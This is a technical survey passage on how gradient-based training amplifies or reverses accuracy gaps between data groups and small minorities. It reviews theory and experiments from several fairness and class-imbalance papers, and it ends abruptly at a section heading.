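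Training on more data from a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on a fixed number of examples, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and repeated each experiment nine times. In one chest X-ray dataset, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether the model had trained only on their X-rays or on none of them. In one dataset of skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from that source.

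A group's initial accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from a larger share. Some of the groups on which the pretrained model did worst barely improved when their share rose. Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the groups lie in the pretrained model's representation, the list of numbers it computes for each input. They prove part of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained, showing that changing the groups' shares cannot change their accuracies much if the groups' representations hardly differ within each class.

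The same condition also limits the accuracy gap. Suppose that, within each class, the probability of any set of representations differs between the groups by at most ε, and that both groups contain the classes in the same proportions. Then no final layer can have an accuracy gap larger than ε. Large amplification with a fixed representation therefore requires groups that the model can at least partly tell apart. The pairs from CIFAR-100 easily meet this requirement, so they are a favourable place to look for the effect. Meeting it is not sufficient, though, because a model may easily recognise blurred images as blurred and still not benefit from training on more of them.

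### How well the finding has held up

Other researchers have repeatedly found accuracy gaps on balanced data. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) attributes gaps between classes to "hardness imbalance", an uneven distribution of learning difficulty that remains when every class has the same number of examples. But such a gap is not evidence of amplification without separate models for comparison.

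Mathematical work on ridge regression has reproduced amplification when comparing joint with separate training, but experiments with images have mostly tested related claims. Claucich and colleagues, for instance, measure difficulty by the gap between groups under balanced joint training, so their measure already includes any amplification.

There is better evidence that ordinary training produces lower accuracy on hard classes than it could. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) proposes larger margins for classes whose features vary more, and a penalty that makes each class more compact in the network's representation. In its tests on seven datasets, including ImageNet, with several kinds of pretrained network, accuracy rose on the hard classes without falling on the easy ones. Some of the original gap was therefore avoidable with the same images,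 although this method, like the gradient penalty, changes the loss and not the optimiser.

Claucich and colleagues' main experiment points to a cause other than a consistent preference for the easy group. They averaged the predictions of up to 20 networks that differed only in random initialisation and the randomness of training. On CelebA, with 80% men in the training data, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women. In one artificial example, it reduced the gap between groups from 1.9 points to almost nothing.

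Averaging mainly removes errors that vary from run to run and should leave any preference that all the runs share. Part of the gap in a single network is therefore random variation that hurts the worse-served group more. Gradient descent contributes to this variation through its starting point and batch order, but that is different from a systematic preference for simplicity. Measuring k for both ensembles and single networks would show how much of the amplification on balanced data is systematic.

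## Group preferences that reverse during training

In most of the experiments so far, one group fell behind early in training and then partly caught up. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) describe cases where the group a classifier favours changes during training, sometimes twice. They can solve their model exactly, so they can trace each change to a property of the data.

### Two groups, two rules, one classifier

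The data follow the teacher-mixture model, which Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Bias-inducing geometries*. A "teacher" is a fixed rule that assigns the labels. The paper's motivating example was drug testing, where researchers historically recruited few women and justified this by saying women's responses varied more.

Each example belongs to one of two groups. Its input x is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution centred on a point specific to the group, and the group's own linear rule gives the label y, which is +1 or −1. Four properties describe the data:

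- The **group share** ρ is the fraction of examples in group 1. Group 2 has the remaining 1 − ρ.
- The **variances** Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how widely each group's inputs spread around their centre.
- The **shift** v is the squared distance of each group's centre from the origin. The two centres lie on opposite sides of it.
- The **rule overlap** T is the cosine of the angle between the two rules. If T = 1, both groups follow the same rule.

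The classifier has a single weight vector w and no separate input for the group. It predicts the sign of its score, w·x/√d. Online SGD trains it on a new example at every step, using the squared loss (y − score)². This loss penalises a score of 3 for a positive example, even though the prediction is correct.

When d is large, a few summary quantities are enough to calculate each group's loss:

M = w · (shift vector) / d

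R₁ = w · (rule of group 1) / d, and likewise R₂

Q = ‖w‖² / d

M measures how far the scores separate the two groups, R₁ and R₂ measure how well the classifier agrees with each rule, and Q is the squared length of the classifier's weight vector. Jain and colleagues prove that random fluctuations in these quantities vanish as d grows, leaving smooth curves they can write down. Time t is the number of training examples divided by d.

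### A fast direction and a slow one

Each SGD step adds (η/√d)(y − score)x to the weights. Along any direction, the weights on average approach their final value at a rate of η times the mean square of the inputs along that direction. The approach is again exponential, as for a quadratic loss, with the mean square as the curvature.

In most directions the mean square is the average variance, Δ_mix = ρΔ₁ + (1 − ρ)Δ₂. Along the line through the two centres, the distance of the centres from the origin adds v. Therefore

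dM/dt = η(v + Δ_mix)(M∞ − M), with timescale τ_M = 1 / (η(v + Δ_mix))

dR/dt ≈ ηΔ_mix(R∞ − R), with timescale τ_R = 1 / (ηΔ_mix)

where M∞ and R∞ are the final values. The second equation is approximate because a rule that overlaps slightly with the shift direction also has a small fast part.

In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups share the same rule, with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The timescales are about 0.12 for the shift and 20 for the rule, so with 1,000 input numbers the classifier learns the shift direction within a few hundred examples but needs tens of thousands to learn the rule. The shift is a spurious feature because group alone predicts the class for 90% of examples. The classifier first aligns almost perfectly with the shift and later almost perfectly with the rule, so Jain and colleagues call the effect of the spurious correlation transient.

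The classifier improves less than its change of direction suggests. In this example, M rises to about 0.80 and stays there, and the shift loses its dominance only because the rest of w grows. With the example's numbers, the paper's formulas give a final classifier that has a cosine of 0.97 with the true rule but still misclassifies about 86% of the exceptions, the examples whose class goes against their group. The centres lie nearly 13 standard deviations from the origin, so even a slight remaining tilt towards the shift moves the boundary a long way.

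These remaining errors come from the squared loss, not from SGD. A linear classifier could follow the true rule perfectly, but it would not minimise the squared loss, so any optimiser that reached the minimum would make nearly the same mistakes. The logistic loss can approach zero on this data only if w turns fully towards the true rule, so with that loss the harm would eventually end, as in the two-weight model of early harm.

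### Class imbalance, then variance, then share

The paper's main example has different rules for the two groups (T = 0.9), a large shift (v = 100) and a small step size (η = 0.03). Group 1 makes up 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for group 2. The examples are 67% positive in group 1 and 56% positive in group 2. The table is calculated from the paper's solution. It adds accuracies because the paper plots only the losses for this example.

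| Time | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 67% | 44% |
| 120 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 85% | 78% |
| End of training | 0.45 | 0.62 | 94% | 85% |

Class imbalance affects training first, because M has a timescale of only 0.33. The centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a positive M raises the scores of group 1 and lowers those of group 2. Most labels are positive in both groups, so this helps group 1 and harms group 2. Group 1 is larger and more imbalanced, so it determines the sign of M, which settles at about 0.23. The classifier now labels everyone in group 1 positive and everyone in group 2 negative, which is worse than chance for group 2. If most labels in group 2 were negative, the same M would help both groups.

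*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) gives a heuristic argument for a similar first phase in another linear classifier. Early training pulls the intercept to zero if the classes are balanced, and otherwise pulls it towards the larger class regardless of where it started.

**Variance** matters next, because larger inputs speed up learning, as stronger features did in the two-weight model. If there is no shift and the two rules are similar, group 2's loss initially falls √(Δ₂/Δ₁) times as fast as group 1's, which would be 2.2 times as fast for these variances. In the example, group 2's loss drops below group 1's at around time 60.

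**Group share combined with variance** determines the end. Each group pulls w towards its own rule with a force proportional to its share times the typical size of its inputs, so without a shift the final classifier agrees better with group 1's rule if

ρ√Δ₁ > (1 − ρ)√Δ₂

Here the left side is 0.75 × 0.316 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.707 = 0.18. The rule therefore favours group 1, whose loss becomes lower again at around time 215. Jain and colleagues call this a double crossing. Without the first phase, the losses cross at most once, with the advantage moving from the group with more variance to the group with the larger product.

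### Crossing losses without crossing accuracies

Throughout this example, Group 1 is more accurate by at least four percentage points, even while its loss is higher. Jain and colleagues name equal accuracy across groups as their measure of fairness, but their theory tracks the squared loss, which also depends on the size of the scores.

The difference is clearest without a shift. If w starts at zero and the steps are small, w then grows along a fixed line from the origin, so every prediction keeps the same sign throughout training. Neither group's accuracy changes, yet the losses can cross. Each group's loss is

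loss = 1 − 2√(2Δ/π) R + ΔQ

As w grows, R increases in proportion to w's length and Q in proportion to the square of that length, so the loss falls at first and may later rise. For a classifier that agrees perfectly with a group's rule, the loss is lowest when Q is 2/(πΔ), which is smaller for groups with larger variance.

The paper gives an example with ρ = 0.8, variances of 0.1 and 1, and a rule overlap of 0.9. The best Q would be about 6.4 for group 1 and 0.64 for group 2, and training ends at about 1.6. In the limit of small steps, group 2's loss falls to 0.40 and then climbs to 0.64 as the weights grow past the best size for that group, while group 1's loss falls steadily to 0.54. The error rates stay at 6.3% for group 1 and 8.0% for group 2 throughout. The losses cross because of a change in how well the size of the scores suits each group, so the crossing would not count as a reversal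 under any measure of bias amplification based on predictions or errors.

The first phase differs in that it changes the classifier's decisions. In the main example, it produces a 23-point accuracy gap within the first few units of time, and the gap later shrinks to nine points.

### Digits, objects and faces

The accuracy gap between groups can also reverse in networks the theory does not cover. Jain and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on artificial data from the model and found a double crossing in both the error rates and the losses, over ten random seeds. It persisted in networks with two to five layers and in hidden layers of 2 to 1,024 units.

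The paper attributes the final preference for group 1 in these simulations to the rule about share and variance. But with the stated settings (ρ = 0.7 and variances of 0.1 and 1), share times standard deviation is 0.22 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 2, so the rule favours group 2. The network did show the double crossing, but the rule does not explain its final preference for group 1.

Three tests used real images:

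- **Rotated digits.** A network with 200 hidden units had to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, each with its own angle of rotation, so that the groups had different rules. One group made up only 10% of the data but was five times as bright. With balanced classes, the network favoured this bright minority first and the dim majority later, as the products of 0.10 and 0.18 predict. When the researchers rotated 30% of one group and 70% of the other, an additional early phase favoured the majority, giving a double crossing. In a separate test, making the dim group brighter made the network learn it faster. (The paper's text and its figure caption swap the panels for these last two tests.)
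- **CIFAR-10.** The researchers divided eight kinds of object into two groups of four, with two kinds in each class. The larger the difference in brightness between the groups, the larger the share the dimmer group needed for equal final losses. With a share of 80%, the dimmer group started behind and ended ahead. Changing the shares barely affected the curves until late in training.
- **CelebA.** A network that had already learned from other images received a new last layer, the only part that the researchers trained. In three tasks, such as recognising eyeglasses on people with and without bags under their eyes, the more accurate group changed during training.

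The digit experiment is the best controlled of the three because the researchers set the brightness directly. In CIFAR-10 they changed brightness by moving kinds of object between groups, which may also have changed how hard each group was to classify. The CelebA tasks show only that crossings occur. The researchers chose to display examples with a crossing, averaged four runs of each, and reported that several other pairs of attributes had no crossing.

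Large language models also show disparities that change during training, though not necessarily for the same reasons. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tracked how the Pythia models predicted the gender of people in various occupations. Biases could emerge suddenly and did not always follow general performance. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's bias grew late in training, as it became better and more confident at predicting "male" than "female". Stopping its training early would have lowered accuracy on a text-completion benchmark by 1.7% and improved the paper's fairness measure by 92.5%.

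### How much of this is due to SGD

When T is below 1, no single linear classifier can label both groups perfectly. An overlap of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so without a shift the two rules disagree on 14.4% of inputs. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 14.4%, however training divides the error between them. A separate linear classifier for each group could label that group perfectly, so the groups are equally easy on their own, and any final gap in their error rates comes from sharing one model.

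A more flexible model could avoid the conflict. If the variances differ and d is large, an input's length almost always reveals its group, so the optimal classifier could apply the appropriate rule with almost no errors. The final disparity in accuracy therefore comes from the linear model and the squared loss, while SGD determines the path towards it.

Step size complicates this division, because SGD with a fixed step size never settles exactly at the minimum. For a single group without a shift, the final loss is

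(1 − 2/π) / (1 − ηΔ/2)

With a step size of η = 0.1, the final loss is 0.38 for a variance of 1 and 0.73 for a variance of 10, although the minimum is 0.36 for both. A large step size can therefore give the high-variance group the higher final loss even if the classifier agrees better with that group's rule. The data and model are the same, so the training procedure causes this part of the disparity. But without a shift, the extra noise lowers both groups' accuracies and does not change which is higher, so this reversal too occurs only in the loss.

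In the simulated networks, Adam with a smaller step size produced much the same double crossing as SGD. Adding weight decay, which changes the loss as well as the training path, reversed the final preference so that it favoured the high-variance group. This fits the theory, since that group does best with small weights.

The theory also leaves out memorisation, because the classifier never sees an example twice. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues instead study a classifier that has finished training on a limited dataset. They report that it may systematically fail to find the right rule even when both groups share one, so a shortage of data can leave a disparity that fresh examples would remove. Later work has extended only parts of the theory to networks that learn their own features. For instance, LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem covers a spurious feature that is learned first, but not groups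 with different variances.

### Early mistakes as a guide to who needs help

Several methods use a model's early mistakes to find disadvantaged examples when the groups are unlabelled. If the disadvantaged group can change during training, the result may depend on when the mistakes are measured. At time 120 in the main example, a method that upweighted high-loss examples would on average give more weight to group 1, which ends up with the lower loss and the higher accuracy. Counting mistakes would be safer here because group 2 has the higher error rate throughout. Jain and colleagues suggest that such reversals may confound existing methods, but they did not test any.

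The best-known method of this kind depends on timing. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model briefly, then train a second model that gives more weight to the training examples the first one misclassified. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. It worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than without the method.

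The mistakes that Liu and colleagues list also show signs of class imbalance. In CelebA, blond men were 10.4 times as common among the mistakes as in the training data, but blond women were also 5.4 times as common, even though they match the correlation between hair colour and sex. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because only 15% of the images show blond people. A preference for the more common class, like that in the first phase of the theory, would produce such mistakes. These examples were still useful. In Waterbirds, removing the corresponding group, waterbirds on water, from the list lowered worst-group accuracy by six points.

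Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate when early mistakes identify the minority. Suppose a share q of the examples matches the correlation, and the first model's prediction differs from the spurious feature with probability e. The minority's share of the mistakes is then

(1 − e)(1 − q) / (eq + (1 − e)(1 − q))

With q = 0.95, this is 72% when e = 0.02 but 32% when e = 0.10, so the method works only if the first model relies almost completely on the spurious feature. The theory of Jain and colleagues suggests that the period of such reliance may be short, and that the early preference may have more to do with class imbalance or variance.

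One response is to deliberately make the first model more biased. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) removes information about the class from the input features before training it, so the model relies on whatever else predicts the label. Another response is to wait until training has finished. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred the Waterbirds training images and recorded which of a fully trained network's predictions changed. About 70% of the minority images changed class, against 7.3% and 3.5% in the two majority groups. Using these changes to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. These results come from a single run on one dataset. Kumar argues that networks memorise the minority images individually, which makes those predictions fragile. If so, the method would have little to detect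 in a model that sees each example only once.

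## Small minorities and the extra training they need

When a part of the data makes up only a few percent of it, gradient descent usually learns the rest first, unless the small part has an advantage such as larger inputs. The practical questions are whether the small part is ever learned as well as the rest and, if so, how long that takes.

### A drop at the start

Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues (1991), in *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets*, studied the slow learning of small networks trained to separate two classes of very different size. The error on the smaller class rose sharply in the first iteration and then fell very slowly.

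In a network with one hidden layer and positive inputs, the two classes provably push every weight in opposite directions at the start of training, so their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. The expected length of each gradient is roughly proportional to the size of its class. The larger class therefore almost entirely determines the direction of the combined update, which increases the error on the smaller class.

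Their remedy was to step in the direction that bisects the angle between the two classes' directions of steepest descent. With small enough steps, this reduces both classes' errors unless the directions are exactly opposite. They compared the two methods from five starting points on each of three tasks, training until at most three examples were still misclassified.

| Task | Examples in the larger and smaller class | Iterations, ordinary gradient | Iterations, bisecting direction |
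|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a grid | 600 and 25 | 19,532 to 43,755 | 116 to 869 |
| Vowel sounds | 450 and 45 | 1,910 to 2,340 | 100 to 383 |
| Irises | 100 and 50 | 1,390 to 1,500 | 163 to 466 |

Both methods used the same data, network and starting weights, so the ordinary gradient step caused most of the delay. Larger steps only partly solved the problem. In one run on the grid, the best step size reduced iterations from 43,755 to 5,416, while the bisecting direction needed 116. Still larger steps made training slower again.

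Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the early deterioration the minority initial drop. For small steps, the loss on the minority class falls only if

1 + C cos φ > 0

where φ is the angle between the two class gradients and C is the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's. Early in training, C is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. At a ratio of 60 to 1, an angle of 91 degrees is enough to make the minority's loss rise.

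The same condition applies to groups. In the two-weight model with a core and a spurious feature, cos φ is (b_c² − b_s²)/(b_c² + b_s²) and C is α/(1 − α). Substituting these into the condition gives b_c² > b_s²(2α − 1), the requirement derived earlier for the minority's margin to rise from the start of training.

Francazi and colleagues tested the effect on 30,000 pictures of animals and 500 of vehicles. Within the first epoch, recall for vehicles (the share the network classified correctly) dropped to zero. Full-batch gradient descent needed about 2,200 steps to reach an average recall of 70% on balanced test images. Scaling each class's gradient to the same length cut this to 122 steps. Without this scaling, training on 5,000 trucks and 714 cars took about 270 steps. The delay thus grew about as fast as the imbalance, as the researchers had predicted, although the two tests used different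 classes.

Equal gradient lengths do not prevent the drop in SGD with small batches. A batch of 61 pictures would contain about 60 animals and one vehicle, and the gradient from a single picture is a poor estimate of the average gradient for vehicles. Scaling it up amplifies the noise along with the signal. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class, repeating minority examples as needed, does work. This reduced the time to 70% recall from about 1,540 steps to 11 and raised the best recall from 81% to 89.3%.

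The recall figures do not measure the harm from gradient descent alone. Balancing the classes changes how much each class counts in training, and that change improves results on a balanced test set. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier for data with 60 animals per vehicle would favour animals in doubtful cases.

### A solution that ignores the minority

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, compare what a model learns from all the data with what it would learn from the majority alone. They split the loss into two parts:

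L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. L₁ is the sum of the losses on majority examples and L₀ is the sum on minority examples, both divided by the total number of examples, so L₀ is small when the minority is small. A value of θ where the gradient of L₁ is zero is a "stereotypical" predictor, because L₁ excludes minority examples. A value of θ where the gradient of the total loss L is zero is a "representative" predictor.

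Their Theorem 1 states that the two kinds of predictor come in close pairs. It uses these quantities, all measured within one region of parameter space:

- δ is the smallest curvature of L₁ in any direction, ignoring its sign, at points where the gradient of L₁ is no longer than some number c.
- τ is an upper limit on both the gradient and the curvature of L₀.
- M limits how quickly the curvatures of L₁ and L₀ change from place to place.

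If τ is smaller than c/2, δ/8 and δ²/(32M), and the predictors are not too near the edge of the region, then each stereotypical predictor θ̂₁ has exactly one representative partner θ̂ with

‖θ̂ − θ̂₁‖ ≤ 4τ/δ

Each minimum of the majority's loss L₁ pairs with a nearby minimum of the combined loss. The gradient of L₁ is zero at θ̂₁ and grows by at least about δ per unit of distance, so a move on the order of τ/δ is enough for it to cancel the minority's gradient, which is at most τ. Since τ is proportional to the minority's share of the data, halving that share halves the limit on the distance between the two minima. In linear regression, the limit is also smaller when the minority's inputs vary less.

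This theorem describes the loss, so it applies to any optimiser that reaches a minimum. It also limits what the minority can gain by moving from one solution to the other, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. Let p be the minority's share and write τ = pg, where g limits the average gradient and curvature per minority example. The average minority loss then differs between the paired solutions by at most

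g × 4τ/δ = 4pg²/δ

If g and δ are fixed, this approaches zero as the minority shrinks. So under the theorem's assumptions, even complete training helps a tiny minority little more than training on the majority alone does.

Large networks seldom meet those assumptions because their training loss is usually flat in some directions, which makes δ zero. Bachoc and colleagues note that a small penalty on the weights removes the flat directions, but δ may then be no larger than the penalty. With a typical weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, τ would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For a 3% minority, the average minority gradient could then not exceed 0.002 anywhere in the region.

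### The majority-training zone

Bachoc and colleagues also ask where in parameter space a step on the full loss helps the majority. They define the majority-training zone as the set of points where

∇L(θ) · ∇L₁(θ) > 0

Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, this zone covers everything except small areas within 2τ/δ of the stereotypical predictors. Inside the zone, the majority's gradient is larger than the minority's, so the minority cannot reverse the direction of the step. In the small areas outside it, training lowers the minority's loss or leaves it unchanged.

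A training step in the majority-training zone may help both groups. The points where training raises the minority's loss form a separate zone. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, this zone can also be large if the minority's own best solution is far from the joint one.

They then derive lower bounds on training time. Let Λ be the largest curvature of L. The gradient at any point is at most Λ times the distance to θ̂, so gradient flow cannot shrink that distance faster than exp(−Λt). They apply this to an "unlucky" path that passes exactly through a stereotypical predictor on its way to the representative one:

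time to reach the stereotypical predictor ≥ (1/Λ) log(δ × starting distance / 4τ)

extra time to catch up ≥ (1/Λ) log(1/ε)

The starting distance is the distance to θ̂, and ε is the fraction of the gap between the two predictors that remains after catching up. The first bound grows slowly as the minority shrinks, adding only 2.3/Λ when the minority is one tenth the size. The second bound does not depend on the minority's size, so it cannot explain why smaller minorities need more extra training.

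### A model with one parameter

The paper's one-dimensional example shows what the bounds leave out. Let the majority and minority losses be

L₁ = x²/2

L₀ = r(x − c)²/2

where r is the weight of the minority relative to the majority. (The paper calls this weight δ, which has a different meaning in Theorem 1.) The majority's best value is 0, the minority's is c, and the full loss is lowest at rc/(1 + r). Starting from −2c, gradient flow passes through 0 and then slowly approaches the final value.

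| Minority weight r | Time to reach the majority's solution | Extra time to close 99% of the remaining gap | Final value of x | Minority loss that unlimited extra training removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 4.19 | 0.091c | 17% |
| 0.01 | 5.26 | 4.56 | 0.0099c | 2% |
| 0.001 | 7.59 | 4.60 | 0.0010c | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 9.90 | 4.60 | 0.0001c | 0.02% |

As the minority shrinks, the extra training time it needs hardly changes, but the benefit of that time almost disappears. The extra time even becomes shorter relative to the first stage. However long training lasts, a minority with a weight of 0.001 still has 99.8% of the loss it had at the majority's solution. Any optimiser that minimised the combined loss of both groups would end at the same value, because both groups share one parameter.

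The first stage also reduces the minority's loss, by 89% between −2c and 0, because increasing x lowers the loss for both groups. If training started at c, the minority's loss would rise throughout training to its final value, and x would never reach the majority's solution.

Bachoc and colleagues point out that debiasing takes a few hundred additional steps with a step size of 0.01 (about 450 for r = 0.01). That number depends mainly on the step size. With a step size of 1/(1 + r), gradient descent would reach the minimum in a single step.

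### A model with room for both

Longer training is far more useful when each class has parameters of its own. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with the loss

L = sum over classes k of π_k w_k² / 2

where π_k is the frequency of class k and w_k is its parameter, with a best value of zero. After t steps of size η, gradient descent gives

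w_k(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)^t w_k(0)

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up 99% of the data loses 99% of its error in one step. A class that makes up 1% needs about 460 steps to do the same, and one that makes up 0.1% needs about 4,600. Much larger steps would make the common class's parameter diverge. But every class eventually reaches zero error, so training long enough fully removes the disparity.

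In this model the majority's loss is flat along the minority's parameter, so δ is zero and Theorem 1 does not apply. The catch-up bound still holds, but it is about a hundred times too low for the 1% class. The theorem and the advice to train longer suit opposite cases, because a minority gains most from extra training when the model can fit it without giving up accuracy on the majority. The full solution then need not be close to the majority's.

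### Experiments with small minorities

Most of the networks in Bachoc and colleagues' experiments had enough capacity to fit both the majority and the minority in the training data. In one test, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of trucks, then continued training on the full dataset, in which about 3% of the pictures were of cars. Over 30 runs, the second stage took 469 epochs on average but changed the parameter vector by only 0.6% of its length.

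The researchers counted 469 epochs until a step no longer reduced the distance to the final parameters by at least 1%, which is different from the time the network took to recognise cars. The starting point was also extreme, because a network that has seen only trucks can call everything a truck. Without weight decay, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident, so there is no true stereotypical minimum to start from. The tiny change in parameters shows that two networks can be close in parameter space and still treat the minority very differently.

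In a related experiment, the network took 600 epochs to classify 99% of the training cars correctly from the majority solution, and 140 from a random start. Overall training accuracy reached 99% after 100 epochs, which is possible even with a third of the cars misclassified. The minority thus needed 40% more training from an ordinary random start, compared with 500% more from the unlucky start at the majority solution.

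Bachoc and colleagues call this relative delay the catch-up overcost:

overcost = (T_minority − T_overall) / T_overall

T_minority and T_overall are the numbers of epochs until minority accuracy and overall accuracy reach the same threshold. To measure the overcost under different imbalances, the experiments reduced one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to a fraction of its 5,000 training pictures and left the other nine intact. A reduction to 1% leaves 50 pictures, about 0.1% of the data. The table gives average overcosts over three runs for SGD, with a threshold of 90%, and for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

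| Network | Parameters | SGD, 1% kept | SGD, 10% kept | SGD, 30% kept | AdamW, 1% kept | AdamW, 10% kept | AdamW, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 326% | 310% | 214% |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291% | 171% | 114% | 401% | 244% | 169% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 465% | 342% | 209% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% | 369% | 327% | 219% |
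| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 220% | 192% | 172% |

Under SGD, no network had an overcost when the class kept 80% of its pictures, so the delay came from the imbalance and not from an unusually difficult class. The overcost grew as the class shrank, as it did in Kunstner and colleagues' model but not in the one-parameter example. The largest networks had the smallest overcosts, though the trend was uneven. SqueezeNet, with 0.7 million parameters, had an overcost of 270% when the class kept 1% of its pictures, lower than VGG11's.

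The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. For ResNet-18 with 1% of the pictures kept, the overcost was 292% at a 90% threshold but 61% at a 99% threshold. Reaching 99% overall takes longer, so the same delay for the minority would be a smaller percentage of that time.

The overcost also varied between datasets. It was 45% for satellite pictures of highways and rivers, where the minority was the 3% of pictures with a bluish tint. It was 416% for the Adult census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a high income.

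### Other training methods

AdamW gave a higher overcost than SGD in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table. AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner, and a shorter T_overall makes the ratio larger, so a higher overcost does not necessarily mean that the minority needed more training. For example, if AdamW reached 90% overall after 10 epochs and SGD after 20, overcosts of 465% and 292% would mean that the minority reached 90% after about 57 epochs with AdamW and 78 with SGD. The AdamW runs also used weight decay and a declining step size, while the SGD runs used neither, so the optimiser was not the only difference between them.

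Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam made much more progress than gradient descent on rare classes. In one test, about 10,000 classes with five examples each made up half the data. Gradient descent barely reduced the loss on that half, while Adam learned both halves. These findings do not contradict the AdamW results, because Kunstner and colleagues measured training loss, not the delay relative to overall accuracy.

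Bachoc and colleagues also tried XGBoost, which builds a classifier by adding decision trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost uses gradients of the loss to construct new trees rather than to update a fixed set of parameters. On the Adult data, it was also slower to fit the minority, so the delay is not specific to neural networks or ordinary gradient descent.

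The XGBoost results also show that training accuracy can be misleading. The table shows results at four of the eight points in training that the paper reports.

| Training time | Minority accuracy, training data | Minority accuracy, test data | Overall accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 86.8% |
| 38.0 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% | 86.2% |
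| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 85.8% |

Training beyond the first eight seconds raised minority accuracy by 18 points on the training data but did not improve it on new cases, apparently because the model was memorising individuals. The overcosts for the neural networks are also based on training accuracy, so they do not show how much longer a developer would have to train to classify new members of the minority accurately. Bachoc and colleagues report that minority accuracy on CIFAR-10 also catches up on test images, but they do not calculate an overcost for test accuracy.

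How the minority is defined also matters. In the Adult data, it consists of high-income women, so every member has the same correct label, and minority accuracy is the share the model predicts to have high incomes. Lowering the decision threshold would raise this share without further learning, but it would also produce more errors for low-income women, whom the study counts in the majority. In both CIFAR tests, the minority is an entire class. Only the satellite pictures have a minority defined without using the label.

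Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, but warn that overparameterised networks can rely on spurious correlations.

### Scoring English learners' answers

Automated scoring of school tests is a current case where the minority is small and partly defined by its label. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied short answers from the California Science Test, which human raters had scored from 0 to 2. About 14% of the answers came from English learners, and English learners' top-scoring answers typically made up less than 1% of all answers.

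The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. They measured the gap between how often English learners and other students received the top score, then subtracted the gap in the human scores from the gap in the model's scores. With two groups, this difference is twice the BiasAmp defined earlier. The model widened the gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. The increase was statistically significant for every question over ten random seeds.

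According to Wang and colleagues, the amplification occurs because high-scoring learners contribute little to the average loss and its gradient. The model may therefore treat the language of other high-scoring students as a sign of knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because any method that minimised the same average loss would give these learners just as little weight.

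Training length is another possible cause. The researchers stopped training when validation accuracy had not improved by at least 0.1 percentage points for three epochs. If 0.5% of the answers come from high-scoring learners, accuracy on those answers would have to rise by 20 percentage points to raise overall accuracy by 0.1 points. The rule could easily end training before accuracy on this group catches up. The researchers did not vary the stopping time, so their results don't show whether more training would have narrowed the gap.

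Its remedy was to add training answers for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners, and a second model filtered out unconvincing results. Adding 20 such answers reduced the amplification from 1.0 points to −0.1 on one question and from 1.4 to 0.5 on another, with little change in overall accuracy. On a third question, the amplification rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7 points, and 20 additional real answers gave the same result. Repeating existing answers from high-scoring learners raised it to 2.0.

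## What fully trained large models do to minorities

Longer training and larger networks do not always help small minorities, although Bachoc and colleagues recommended both. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained large models until they made no errors on the training data, using a loss that gave every group equal weight. The models still misclassified many new minority examples, and smaller models did better.

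### Larger models, worse results for the smallest groups

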